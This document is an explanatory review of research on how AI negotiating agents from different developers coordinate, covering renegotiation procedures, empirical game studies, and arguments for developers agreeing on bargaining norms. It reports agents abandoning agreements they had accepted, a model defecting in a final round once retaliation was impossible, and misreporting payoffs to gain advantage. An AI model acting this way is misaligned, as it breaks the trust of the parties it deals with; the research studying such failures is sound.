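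DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the companies don't need another negotiation to choose the selection rule in step 3. A company that dislikes the rule can shorten its list to compensate, so the same outcomes are available under every selection rule. The companies still need to use the same rule, but they have no reason to prefer one to another, so choosing it is a problem of pure coordination.

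DiGiovanni and colleagues show that in any game of this kind, principals can hold beliefs that prevent them from doing better than (2, 1), even if they renegotiate repeatedly. As noted earlier, (2, 1) is also the most that two agents can earn when each company follows its preferred norm and neither agent is exploitable. Renegotiation can therefore reach that limit, but a third of the possible value is still lost.

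The bound can also be very unequal. In the lopsided game with plans X (15, 10) and Y (1, 11), the bound is (1, 10), because the unreasonable plan Y is still Pareto-optimal. Just having Y available reduces what the first company can be sure of from 15 to 1. If the companies agreed beforehand to rule out outcomes that fail the swap test, Y could have a probability of at most one third in any lottery with X, and the bound would rise to (10.33, 10). So companies can benefit from agreeing on what is unreasonable even if they disagree about what is fair.

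The assumption most open to doubt is that each principal is certain the other program won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate or for adding the extra outcomes to its list. DiGiovanni and colleagues think it implausible that a program would punish a counterpart whose behaviour towards it is otherwise the same. But in a commitment race, a company might deploy a program that gives way only to agents that can't renegotiate. A principal facing such a program would do worse by adding the renegotiation step. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open which realistic conditions would break the assumption.

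### Code, promises and payoffs

Renegotiation is the most technically demanding procedure. Each program must recognise that the other renegotiates and work out what the two defaults would do. Companies normally can't inspect each other's agents, and even with full access they would find it hard to predict a language model's choices, because it can answer the same question differently each time. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that weaker forms of conditional commitment could play a similar role. Countries could pass climate laws that take effect only if other countries pass matching ones, and smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, could carry out a transaction only if another contract meets stated terms. Researchers are still studying how widely safe improvements apply outside the idealised models, for example in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe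 Pareto Improvements* (2026).

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* considers commitments that the other side can verify only afterwards. For example, two companies might let an auditor read their agents' instructions once the deal is over. This requires less of the agents, but it protects a company only if the other company would lose more from being caught than it gained by cheating.

The companies also have to keep promises that both would like to break. When the three-way lottery comes up as a failure, each company would rather have either plan than nothing. But if they redraw after every failure, they end up with B half the time and S half the time, which pays 3 and 1.5, the same as the fair coin. If the first company considers the coin too generous to its counterpart, it will agree to the lottery only if it believes they won't redraw after a failure. Van Damme's procedure also needs a promise,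 because a company whose demand falls in every round must not leave halfway through.

All of these methods need information about payoffs. Van Damme's admissible rules don't require the companies to agree on a common unit, but they depend on each company's attitude to risk, which it can misreport. Kıbrıs reports that when two sides divide a single good under the Nash rule and both exaggerate their tolerance of risk, they get equal shares. In the pie example, the risk-averse agent would get half instead of the third it would get under the Nash rule with honest reports.

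DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that both principals know all the payoffs. If they don't, a principal can manipulate the bound by misreporting its own payoffs. Suppose the second company claims that plan B is worth 1.5 to it instead of 1. A lottery that gives both companies their reported minimum would then select B with probability 0.2, S with probability 0.6 and failure with probability 0.2. The second company's true expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.4, while the first still gets 2.

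*Lying in negotiations*, a forum post, describes a general trade-off of this kind, in which rules that allow larger gains from trade are also easier to exploit by lying. It suggests either accepting smaller gains or finding out what the other side really values, for instance by inspecting its code and history. The second remedy fits well with renegotiation, which already requires readable code. But a company that opens its agent to inspection may also reveal the lowest offer it would accept, which a counterpart could use in every later negotiation.

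## How language-model agents from different developers coordinate

Procedures for settling disagreements work best when each agent follows a rule that someone can write down. Language-model agents rarely follow such a rule. The terms they request and accept depend on their developers' training, their principals' instructions and what the other side has just written. Two such agents may fail to agree because of different norms, a misunderstanding, a broken promise or a failure to notice the best deal. Researchers have recorded many such failures since 2023, but few of their tests separate the causes.

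### Matching without messages

Early tests suggested that language models were better at cooperating than at taking turns. In 2023, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play short repeated games with each other, with people and with simple strategies (*Playing repeated games with large language models*). The models did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma family and poorly in the Battle of the Sexes, also called Bach or Stravinsky. GPT-4, now obsolete, kept choosing the option it preferred even when its partner alternated. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), coordination improved significantly when the model was prompted to predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

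Even copies of the same model can struggle to coordinate in the Battle of the Sexes. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies that could not exchange messages but were told that their counterpart was the same model. The copies scored above the equilibrium benchmark in most types of two-player game, but open-weight models (which anyone can download) scored below it in the Battle of the Sexes and in games where the players must choose differently. Larger models were not reliably better.

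Copies of the same model have an advantage when they only need to make the same choice, because the reasoning that leads one copy to an option will probably lead the other there too. This similarity can hurt them in the Battle of the Sexes, where each copy has a different favourite, so they mismatch if both insist or both give way.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared far more systems, testing 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and almost 52,000 trials. The coordination score, the share of rounds in which the players' choices matched, stayed between 0.62 and 0.85 for every model. Affonso interprets this as convergence, but the score pools six games. Two are versions of the Battle of the Sexes, with payoffs of 10 and 7. Two are stag hunts, in which both players prefer the same outcome but the choice that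 leads to it is riskier. The others are a focal-point game and matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching.

A decent pooled score can therefore hide failure in the Battle of the Sexes, for which Affonso gives no separate rates. Players who randomised privately in equilibrium would match in about 48% of rounds in that game, and ideal play in matching pennies produces a match half the time. A model that did no better than this, but matched every time in the other three games, would still score 0.74 if all six counted equally. About half of the reported range is thus compatible with having no real ability to settle a conflict over which option to choose.

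The nine frontier models in the study played only against programmed strategies, such as always choosing one option or alternating, with one trial per pairing. An agent can match a partner that always makes the same choice by copying its last move, so these trials test whether a model will follow, not whether two agents that prefer different options can agree on one. Matches between models used 16 other systems, most of them small, with five trials per pairing in each game.

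### Cooperating without sharing a norm

In games with a temptation to defect, the models differed much more. Averaged over ten games, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation also changed between model generations, falling from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini) among OpenAI's small models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. A company that updates the model behind its agent may therefore change how the agent treats its partners, even if the agent's instructions stay the same.

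The table gives four of Affonso's models, with the percentage of moves on which each cooperated. All four have since had successors.

| Model | Overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Last round of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

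The overall rates are not strictly comparable, because the frontier models faced different opponents from the small ones. Opus 4.6 made 72% of its moves just after its partner had cooperated, compared with 50% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If Haiku had met cooperation as often as Opus did, and responded as it usually does, its cooperation rate would have been about 14 points higher, nearly half the gap between the two. Not all of that difference comes from the choice of opponents, because a model also influences how its partner behaves. The gap between Opus and GPT-5 Nano would remain large after the same adjustment, because GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated, even with a partner that had just done so.

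Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both look cooperative, but they differ in the last round. Gemini cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. If the two played each other, Gemini might defect in the last round while Opus was still cooperating. This is a guess, because the study did not pair them.

Models also differ in how readily they punish. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could spend resources to punish others. Claude punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. If that difference carries over to bargaining, two agents that agree on a plan could still disagree about how to respond to a mistake.

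These results don't show which of several cooperative outcomes a model prefers, because the Prisoner's Dilemma has only one obvious candidate. A better guide is a game in which two players each demand a share of 100 tokens and get nothing if the demands exceed 100. Sixteen models played this game against each other, and their average demands ranged from 32 to 51 tokens. The more cooperative models did not demand less. Two agents that each demand 32 leave 36 tokens unclaimed, and two that each demand 51 get nothing. Most pairs in that range would reach a deal, but an equal split stands out in a symmetric game, so easy agreement there is little evidence about the running example.

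The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that fairness was central when models cooperated, although the results depended on the prompt and the model. Affonso found that Claude models used the word "fairness" two to three times as often as other developers' models. In the running example, an agent could use that word to defend either plan S or the coin toss.

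### Focal points and contested discs

To coordinate without exchanging messages, two agents need the same option to stand out to both of them. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) studied this in more than 20 models, using 28 multiple-choice questions that other researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Any match counted as a success, so no player had a reason to prefer one answer over another.

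When told to coordinate, the seven open-weight models in the main comparison did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The models tended to pick central options, while people also drew on cultural associations. Asking the models for the answer most culturally relevant to people raised their performance to the human level or above.

Models from the same family made matching choices more often than models in a mixed group. More reasoning did not improve matching and sometimes reduced it. After long reasoning, GPT-oss-120B often chose the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Two agents that do this will match only by chance if they see the options in different orders. Two companies could make this habit useful by giving their agents the same list in the same order.

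Aharon and colleagues show formally that if different equilibria stand out to two players, there may be no focal point that both will choose. Agents from two developers can therefore fail to coordinate even in pure coordination games, where their interests align.

In the same study, a game called the Bargaining Table added a conflict of interest. Two players look at discs on a board, and each assigns every disc to itself or to the other player. If they agree on who gets a disc, that player receives its value; otherwise, both lose 20% of that value. The researchers paired OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models with previously recorded choices by students, and tried giving the models several different instructions.

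| Model | Instruction | Model's mean payoff | Human player's mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | None added | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| GPT-oss-20B | Be greedy | 25.3 | 15.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | None added | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | Be greedy | 27.3 | 31.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | Be cooperative | 29.1 | 32.9 |

Telling either model to be greedy reduced both its own payoff and the other player's. Without added instructions, the larger model earned no more than the smaller one, but the human player earned 70% more when playing with the larger model. A principal that looked only at its own results would have seen no difference between the two models. The students had made their choices in advance, so they could not respond to a greedy agent by yielding or holding out. Models from different developers also never played each other.

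### Talking about shared resources

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash and found that communication makes a large difference. Two agents played four-round games in which they shared a stock of materials such as wood and stone. Each had private projects, such as turning three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. Each agent could send up to five messages before they ordered materials simultaneously. If their combined orders exceeded the stock of any material, both got nothing.

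The researchers measured conflict by dividing the most the agents could earn together by the sum of what each could have earned with the stock to itself. A ratio of 1 meant their goals were fully compatible, and 0.5 meant they conflicted most. Working alone with all the information, every model could find the best joint plan, so failures in the game could not be due to difficult arithmetic alone.

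Talking raised the average joint earnings of copies of the same model from 18.0% to 63.2% of the optimum when their goals conflicted most, and from 56.8% to 87.2% when their goals were compatible. The researchers did not test mixed pairs without talking, so these figures don't show how much talking helps agents from different developers.

Mixed pairs did surprisingly well when they could talk. The next table covers the games with the most conflict. Its last column divides joint earnings by the share of rounds in which the orders fitted the stock, to show how good the plans were in those rounds.

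| Pair | Rounds over the limit | Share of joint optimum | Share in the other rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini with a copy | 22.7% | 68.2% | 88% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with a copy | 30.0% | 63.7% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 with a copy | 38.8% | 56.8% | 93% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 Mini | 10.6% | 79.8% | 89% |
| GPT-5 Mini with Qwen 3.5 | 16.9% | 74.0% | 89% |
| Qwen 3.5 with Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 63.8% | 90% |

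Mixed pairs outperformed pairs of copies almost entirely because they avoided orders that exceeded the stock, not because they found better plans. Sonnet with GPT-5 Mini reached the exact optimum in 34.4% of rounds, compared with 38.4% for two copies of GPT-5 Mini. Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour help when goals conflict. One possible mechanism is that one model leads and the other follows. Sonnet accepted 44% of its partner's explicit proposals and GPT-5 Mini only 21%, so a mixed pair has a more natural follower than two copies of GPT-5 Mini do. But two copies of Sonnet, which should both follow easily, exceeded the stock in 30% of rounds, so readiness to accept proposals can't be the whole explanation.

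This result seems to conflict with the focal-point study, where models from the same family did better. But thinking alike helps agents that must guess the same answer, whereas agents that want the same scarce wood benefit if one of them backs off. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) similarly reports that stronger models can worsen the collective outcome when resources are scarce, and links this to agents with similar training converging in their strategies. In Yao and colleagues' game, individual ability mattered more when there was less conflict. At a ratio of 0.8, GPT-5 Mini earned 77.4% of the optimum with the weaker Qwen model and 85.6% with a copy of itself.

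The researchers built the games so that the best joint plan could favour either agent, so taking turns would often have been a good solution. Yet in games that kept the same projects throughout, the agent with the higher reward changed between consecutive rounds only 16.3% of the time, and only 2.2% of games alternated through all four rounds. A model labelled the transcripts and marked appeals to fairness in 17.4% of rounds and threats in 2.4%.

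In 41.7% of the rounds where orders exceeded the stock, an agent was labelled as having abandoned an apparent agreement, though the labelling model agreed only moderately with human annotators on some labels. In some of these rounds, an agent proposed a split, its partner accepted, and the agent then worked out a new order without referring to its proposal. In others, the agent noticed a more profitable order and placed it instead. The partner would see a broken promise in both cases, but only the second resembles deliberate insistence.

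### Agents trading for real people

Most of these experiments use invented payoffs, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the actual belongings of 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. After a short interview with its principal, each agent traded for a week without consulting that person again. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. They haggled in ordinary language, with no set procedure.

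In one negotiation over a broken folding bicycle, the seller's agent asked $75, the buyer's offered $55, and they split the difference at $65. Both agents already had this norm, which let them settle quickly. But it favors whichever agent opens with the more extreme price, because the final price is halfway between the two opening prices.

Anthropic ran two parallel markets in which some agents used Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, and others used Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant an even deal. The people Haiku represented therefore got worse prices on average and didn't notice.

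Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or, after accounting for asking prices, on their sale price. Buyers with aggressive agents didn't pay less either. However, every agent came from one developer, and the principals were colleagues. An agent that failed to agree with one partner could also often try another, which two companies that depend on a single joint project can't do.

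*From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 commercial tasks and found that they reached agreement easily but rarely on good terms. Claude's contracts were efficient, meaning close to the highest possible total value, 21.2% of the time, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4. When the study also required contracts to be fair, judged by the product of the two sides' gains, the rates fell to 8.5% for Claude and 8.1% for GPT-5.4. The gap narrowed because many of Claude's efficient contracts were lopsided.

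Groups of people and groups of language models can earn similar totals while making different kinds of offers. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people and several AI systems play the same three-player trading game. In the medium-difficulty version, groups of people captured 59% of the available gains and language-model groups captured up to 62%. People proposed trades that looked fairer but were refused more often, while GPT-4o made concessions that other copies usually accepted. The researchers never mixed the groups, and the language models they tested are now old.

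Qian and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alex Imas and co-workers in which people wrote the prompts for agents that negotiated for them. The agents' results varied more than those of people negotiating directly, although some had predicted that using agents would make results more uniform.

### Telling different norms from other failures

Equal splits in these experiments often show that nobody searched for a better division, even though they look like the clearest sign of a fairness norm. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), which proposes an experiment, gives a simple example. Two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. The first values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second the reverse. If they halve both goods, each gets a value of 150. If each takes all of the good it values more, each gets 200. The second division also gives the agents equal value and makes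 both better off, so every impartial welfare function that respects Pareto improvements ranks it higher.

In the resource game, the two agents ordered equal amounts of a shared material in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds fell short of the joint optimum. The joint optimum is the utilitarian standard, so an agent that deliberately accepted a smaller total for the sake of equality would be scored as failing. The shortfall alone therefore doesn't prove that the agents made a mistake.

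Yao and colleagues ran another test that helps decide between these explanations, in which they showed Qwen 3.5 and GPT-5 Mini each other's projects before the conversation began. Equal splits that missed the optimum fell from 5.0% of rounds to 1.7%. Agents with a firm preference for equality should have kept making these splits, so most of them were probably a shortcut taken by agents that lacked information about their partner's needs.

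In the same test, rounds over the limit fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, so missing information explains about a third of the remaining collisions. The rate of abandoned agreements changed little, from 14.8% to 13.8%. Agents also became more likely to repeat a mediocre plan when they could have improved on it, doing so in 46.7% of such rounds, up from 23.1%. These are failures to carry out or revise a plan, and they would also affect agents that fully shared a norm.

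To isolate the effect of agents' goals, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Sharing the Road*, used the same small open-weight model, Gemma 3 12B, for every agent and varied the goals. One agent represented self-driving cars and the other human drivers, and each claimed a share of the road. The researchers told each agent either to take as much as possible or to seek a division fair to both. The agents reached agreement if, within five rounds, their claims added up to no more than the whole road.

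| Self-driving cars' agent | Human drivers' agent | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 31.9% |
| Aggressive | Fair | 54.8% |
| Fair | Aggressive | 83.7% |
| Fair | Fair | 99.3% |

The model was the same throughout, so its skill can't explain a rise from 32% to 99%. Two fair agents sometimes claimed too little and left road unused, but 73% of their meetings ended in an efficient agreement, compared with 31% for two aggressive agents. When the two populations were equally dense, two aggressive agents agreed in only 1 of 15 trials, even though halving the road was the obvious solution.

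Project Deal found no significant effect from aggressive instructions, which seems hard to reconcile with this, but differences between the settings could explain it. Anthropic's agents could look for another buyer, and most of their principals' instructions included prices. Zhou and colleagues' agents could deal only with each other, and the aggressive ones were told to maximise their share even at the other's expense. They also lost fairly little if the talks failed, because each side still got a share of the road in proportion to its traffic, reduced by about a third for the delay. Project Deal's result doesn't show that a company's instructions won't matter when it has only one possible partner.

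In the road experiment, the agents came closer to a dispute over norms when the researchers gave them facts about traffic safety. Agreement between an aggressive agent for self-driving cars and a fair one for human drivers fell from 70.4% to 54.8%. The fair agent had begun to argue that people react more slowly and need more space. It apparently took fairness to mean meeting each side's needs, so it asked for more. An agent told to "be fair" has to interpret fairness itself, and another developer's model might interpret it differently.

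Some evidence suggests that models share a default. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) repeated an experiment in which groups discuss principles for distributing income. Of 33 groups of AI agents, 29 chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum to the worst-off, compared with 23 of 34 human groups. But the principle does not specify the minimum, so agents that all endorse it could still pick different plans. In the running example, a minimum payoff of 1 leads to plan B, which has the higher average, a minimum of 1.5 leads to the fair coin, and a minimum of 2 leads to plan S.

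Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, came closer to the disagreement that Stastny and colleagues describe. They had pairs of agents negotiate over scarce hospital beds, ventilators and drugs for eight patients, and chose cases in which no allocation was best under every welfare function. One agent received texts on an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism. It partly moderated a partner that the researchers had biased towards certain demographic groups. But the partner always had either no assigned framework or a prejudice, so the study did not test a disagreement between two defensible views of fairness. Chaki and colleagues also found that agents did not consistently pursue the framework they had received. A disagreement between two such agents would therefore be hard to interpret without first checking that each followed its assigned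 framework.

Models can mostly follow a norm once they know it. *NormGym* (2026) measures how well agents do in communities with their own norms. A planning program that ignored the norms completed all its tasks but scored zero on joint success, while a language model that knew the norm scored between 83% and 100% on that measure. Finding out which norm applies is harder, and an agent that meets another company's agent may have no established community to learn it from.

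The experiments therefore show that agents from different developers can coordinate, and that broken agreements and missing information cause many of their failures. They also show that opposed aims can block agreement even between two copies of one model. They don't yet show how often two developers' agents fail because each sincerely follows a different standard of fairness. To test this directly, researchers could give two developers' models the payoffs for plans B and S from the running example, tell one to seek the largest total and the other equal payoffs, and let them talk over many rounds. They would then repeat the test with matching instructions, and with two copies of each model. If failures depended on the instructions, regardless of which models were paired, norms would be the cause. Failures that depended on the pairing, regardless of the instructions, would instead come from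 what the developers had trained into the models.

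## Agreement among developers before deployment

If developers can train clashing norms into their models, they can also agree on compatible norms before deployment. Torges argues that they should, because the agents may be unable to agree on norms later.

### The case for settling early

Torges's first premise is that separate training makes clashing norms more likely. During training, failing to reach agreement usually lowers an agent's reward, so the agent learns to reach agreement with counterparts like those it trains with. It may never have trained with anything like another developer's agent. Torges compares this to people raised in different cultures. In the ultimatum game, average offers from Western university students usually fell between 42% and 48% of the pot, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies also find less cooperation between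 cultures than within them, though Torges considers this weak evidence because people may simply distrust strangers. The LOLA agents support the premise more directly, since they matched half as often with agents from other training runs as with their training partners.

The second premise is that more capable agents can't be counted on to fix the problem. Torges cites the Cuban missile crisis, in which two governments came close to nuclear war although both regarded it as a catastrophe. Torges argues that a settlement would not have been guaranteed even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had been superintelligent, because skill at bargaining does not determine which of several acceptable settlements to choose. Training may also fix an agent's preferences between bargaining rules, and any procedure for choosing a rule favours someone. The argument shows that agents could fail to agree, but not that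 they are likely to.

The third premise is that developers can agree more easily than their agents could, because developers are less sure what they will want in future, which bargaining rule they would prefer and what each arrangement would bring them. They are much surer that avoiding conflict is worthwhile. The more alike the possible arrangements look, the closer developers are to facing a pure coordination problem, which they can solve by talking.

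The running example shows how much ignorance this requires. Suppose two developers must decide now whether all their agents will play B or S in such projects. Each project involves one customer of each developer. The first developer's customer is in the first company's position in a share r of the projects, and the second developer's customer is in that position in the rest. The first developer's customers would average 4r + (1 − r) = 1 + 3r under B and 2 under S, so the first developer prefers B if r is above 1/3. Likewise, the second prefers B if r is below 2/3.

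| r | First developer's customers: B, S | Second developer's customers: B, S | Preferred plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2 | 1, 2 | B and S |
| 0.75 | 3.25, 2 | 1.75, 2 | B and S |
| 0.5 | 2.5, 2 | 2.5, 2 | Both B |

If both developers expect r to be between 1/3 and 2/3, they agree. If they expect it to be 0.75, they still disagree, but the second developer would gain by holding out for S only if the first gave in with probability above 7/8. When r is 1, that threshold is only 1/2. Partial ignorance of r can therefore make agreement easier to reach even when it doesn't remove the dispute.

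The premise does not hold for developers who already know which side their customers will be on. A developer that sells purchasing agents to large retailers can be fairly sure its customers will be buyers. A general-purpose developer whose customers include both buyers and sellers is closer to neutral, at least until it collects data on who gains from each rule.

Torges adds that human negotiators tend to fear losses and to be insensitive to very large stakes, which should make them more eager to avoid a disaster than to win a larger share. They may also not know the full range of possible deals. Torges quotes Young, who argued in 1989 that this uncertainty gives negotiators reason to explore options together, whereas those who know the range start manoeuvring for the deal that suits them best. But negotiators who don't know the range may settle for a deal that is worse for everyone than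 one they never found.

### Who chooses first

Torges uses a toy model of two developers to see whether they would agree without outside help. Both know about the problem and can solve it, and coordinating takes almost no resources. Each prefers any shared arrangement to none, but they rank the arrangements differently, as in the game Bach or Stravinsky.

| Order of choice | Matching situation in AI development | Expected result |
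|---|---|---|
| One after the other | One developer is clearly ahead | The follower adopts the leader's arrangement |
| At the same time | A close race, in which each fixes its design before seeing the other's | Uncertain |
| Repeatedly | Both keep releasing improved versions | Uncertain, because each may hold out for a better arrangement later |

A developer in a close race could try to become the leader by committing itself publicly and letting others verify its design. But in the first row, the developer that commits first has the advantage. Torges suggests requiring developers to test new systems against existing ones, which would lead later developers to adapt to the first, but warns that this requirement could make developers race harder to deploy.

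Once developers have agreed, they should need little monitoring, because breaking the agreement would only cause a mismatch that also hurts the developer that broke it. Torges acknowledges that real organisations are less consistent. New leaders may value an old agreement differently, and a developer may back out once carrying it out becomes a burden.

The agreement is also less stable if the agents can switch norms, because a developer can then gain by breaking it and letting the other side's agents adapt. Developers would therefore have to agree on both the norm and when their agents may switch from it.

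### Compatible agents or a joint system

Torges considers two remedies. Developers can build separate systems with compatible features, or they can build one system together.

They probably can't write a shared norm directly into their models, because a trained network contains its norms only implicitly. They could instead agree on features of training, such as the rewards or the environments in which agents learn to bargain. Torges gives several examples:

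- a welfare function for all the systems to maximise, with rules for detecting and punishing departures
- a procedure for high-stakes negotiations, in which the agents first combine their reports of the situation into one game and then apply an agreed solution to it
- common instructions for the people who approve or reject an agent's behaviour in training
- written guidelines for bargaining, if developers use natural language to constrain their systems.

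The last two fit language models best because developers already train these models with human feedback and written principles. These two also leave the most room for interpretation. In the road-sharing experiment, an agent told to be fair began to ask for more when it learned that human drivers need more space.

A joint system could come from a shared engineering project or a full merger. Torges prefers this remedy from an impartial point of view, because a single system has no other system to bargain with and the agreement is harder to break. The developers would still have to settle the dispute over shares while designing the system, by deciding how it trades off their goals or how much of the joint company each owns.

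According to Torges, compatible features take less effort to arrange and enforce than a joint project. Finding partners is easy for both, and negotiating could be hard for both. The clearest difference is in enforcement, because compatible features are largely self-enforcing, while a joint project needs managers, staff and rules for two formerly separate teams. This gap grows as more developers join. Torges knows of no case in which organisations merged or built a single system to solve a coordination problem. Countries joined projects such as CERN and Concorde mainly to share costs that were too high for one country.

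Even so, Torges expects a joint system if there are only a few private developers and they take the stakes seriously enough. Torges treats the developers as the parties whose interests clash, but in commercial use those parties are usually the developers' customers. If two developers merged and sold one model to both companies in the running example, each company would still instruct its own copy to serve its own interests. To remove the bargaining, the companies would have to let one system act for both of them, like the single coordinators that outperformed teams of separate agents in the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, but rivals may not want to share a negotiator.

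### How much developers control

Customers who use the same model already share part of a norm, though no one negotiated it. Torges anticipates this, as well as the possibility that all developers adopt one outside company's bargaining module because it works best. Copies of one trained model also avoid a problem seen in LOLA agents, whose separate training runs produced different norms.

How often this helps depends on how concentrated the market is. Suppose four developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the agents, and agents meet at random. Both agents then run on the same developer's model in 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 30% of meetings. The other 70% are between different developers' models, which can behave very differently in games with a temptation to defect. Agents running on the same model can also fail to agree. Two copies of one small model, both told to bargain aggressively, agreed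 on how to share the road only 32% of the time.

Instructions matter because developers let customers change much of a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Under it, companies that build on Claude can adjust or restrict its default behaviour within Anthropic's limits. Claude should generally follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, and there is an obvious business reason for "don't accept less than 4".

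OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly ranks instructions in a chain of command. OpenAI's fundamental rules come first, followed by its other system-level rules, instructions from the company that built the application, and instructions from the user. Guidelines come last, and a model can set them aside if the context suggests that the user wants something else. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the chain of command was fundamentally unchanged. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new version bars a model from letting inferred preferences override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. An agent that inferred from past conversations that its user likes fair deals would still have to obey an instruction to hold out for B.

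A norm agreed between developers would therefore be only a default unless they ranked it above their customers' instructions. In the 2025 version, OpenAI reserved its highest rank mostly for prohibitions, such as not contributing to catastrophes or breaking the law. A rule for dividing the profits of a joint project would not fit there. Customers might also move to a developer that let them bargain as they liked.

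Developers also change their models often. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant, a model since superseded, in January 2026, which made the model's default personality more conversational. A week later, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o and several other models. It also revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, before the October revision.

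OpenAI announced all these changes, but a company has little reason to follow the release notes for the model its counterpart uses, so the other agent's behavior may seem to change without notice. None of these changes was aimed at bargaining, and a friendlier tone may not change which offers an agent accepts. However, cooperation rates have shifted sharply between generations of some models, so an agreement between developers would need to include repeated tests of new versions. Torges suggests training environments or tournaments in which different developers' systems interact before deployment.

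### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution, by Askell and colleagues, describes a situation almost identical to the running example, in which Claude negotiates for one person against an AI agent, possibly another copy of Claude, that represents someone else. It distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, from the wider group of people whose interests it should take into account. The other side in a negotiation belongs only to the wider group.

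The table compares this with the Model Spec. Except where it gives a later date, the last column describes the October 2025 version.

| | Claude's constitution | Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the other side's agent | Claude need not follow them | Tool output and quoted text carry no authority by default |
| Interests of people on the other side | Claude should be considerate but not represent them | The model considers third parties' likely preferences when interpreting instructions; since October 2026, it should also attend to the circumstances of those affected |
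| Treatment of other agents | Courteous if they are courteous, wary if they are hostile | The model should judge whether a counterparty is trustworthy before using a tool that involves it |
| Deception | Claude should basically never deceive anyone it deals with | Prohibited in autonomous work unless instructions explicitly authorise it |

None of these provisions specifies how to divide gains. Two Claude agents could follow all of Anthropic's provisions and still disagree, with one explaining why its company needs B and the other why its company needs S. Honesty would remove some obstacles, since an honest agent wouldn't knowingly exaggerate a plan's value to its company, as in the earlier renegotiation example. But Claude may decline to reveal information, and a company can give its agent false figures.

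Askell and colleagues argue that Claude should be honest partly because it deals with so many people. This puts it in an "unusually repeated game", where a lie that seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. The same reasoning applies to bargaining, since a model known for giving in to extreme demands would invite them from everyone it dealt with. A developer can see this effect across its customers, who each see only their own deals.

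The October 2026 Model Spec comes closer to covering norms in general. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec is built around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms. This helps when a trade has an established custom, such as splitting the difference, but it can't settle a dispute in which each company considers a different norm relevant.

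Mowshowitz objects that the five values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI's approach, based on rules of action, has moved further from Anthropic's emphasis on character. If so, the two companies would find it harder to adopt a common text on bargaining, and might interpret the same sentence differently in training.

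The norms that Stastny and colleagues define include punishment for departures, but the 2025 Model Spec doesn't allow a model to make itself an enforcer of law or morality. A model could refuse an unfair offer in order to get its principal a better deal, but not simply to punish the unfairness. Models would therefore need instructions that authorise any penalties built into a shared norm.

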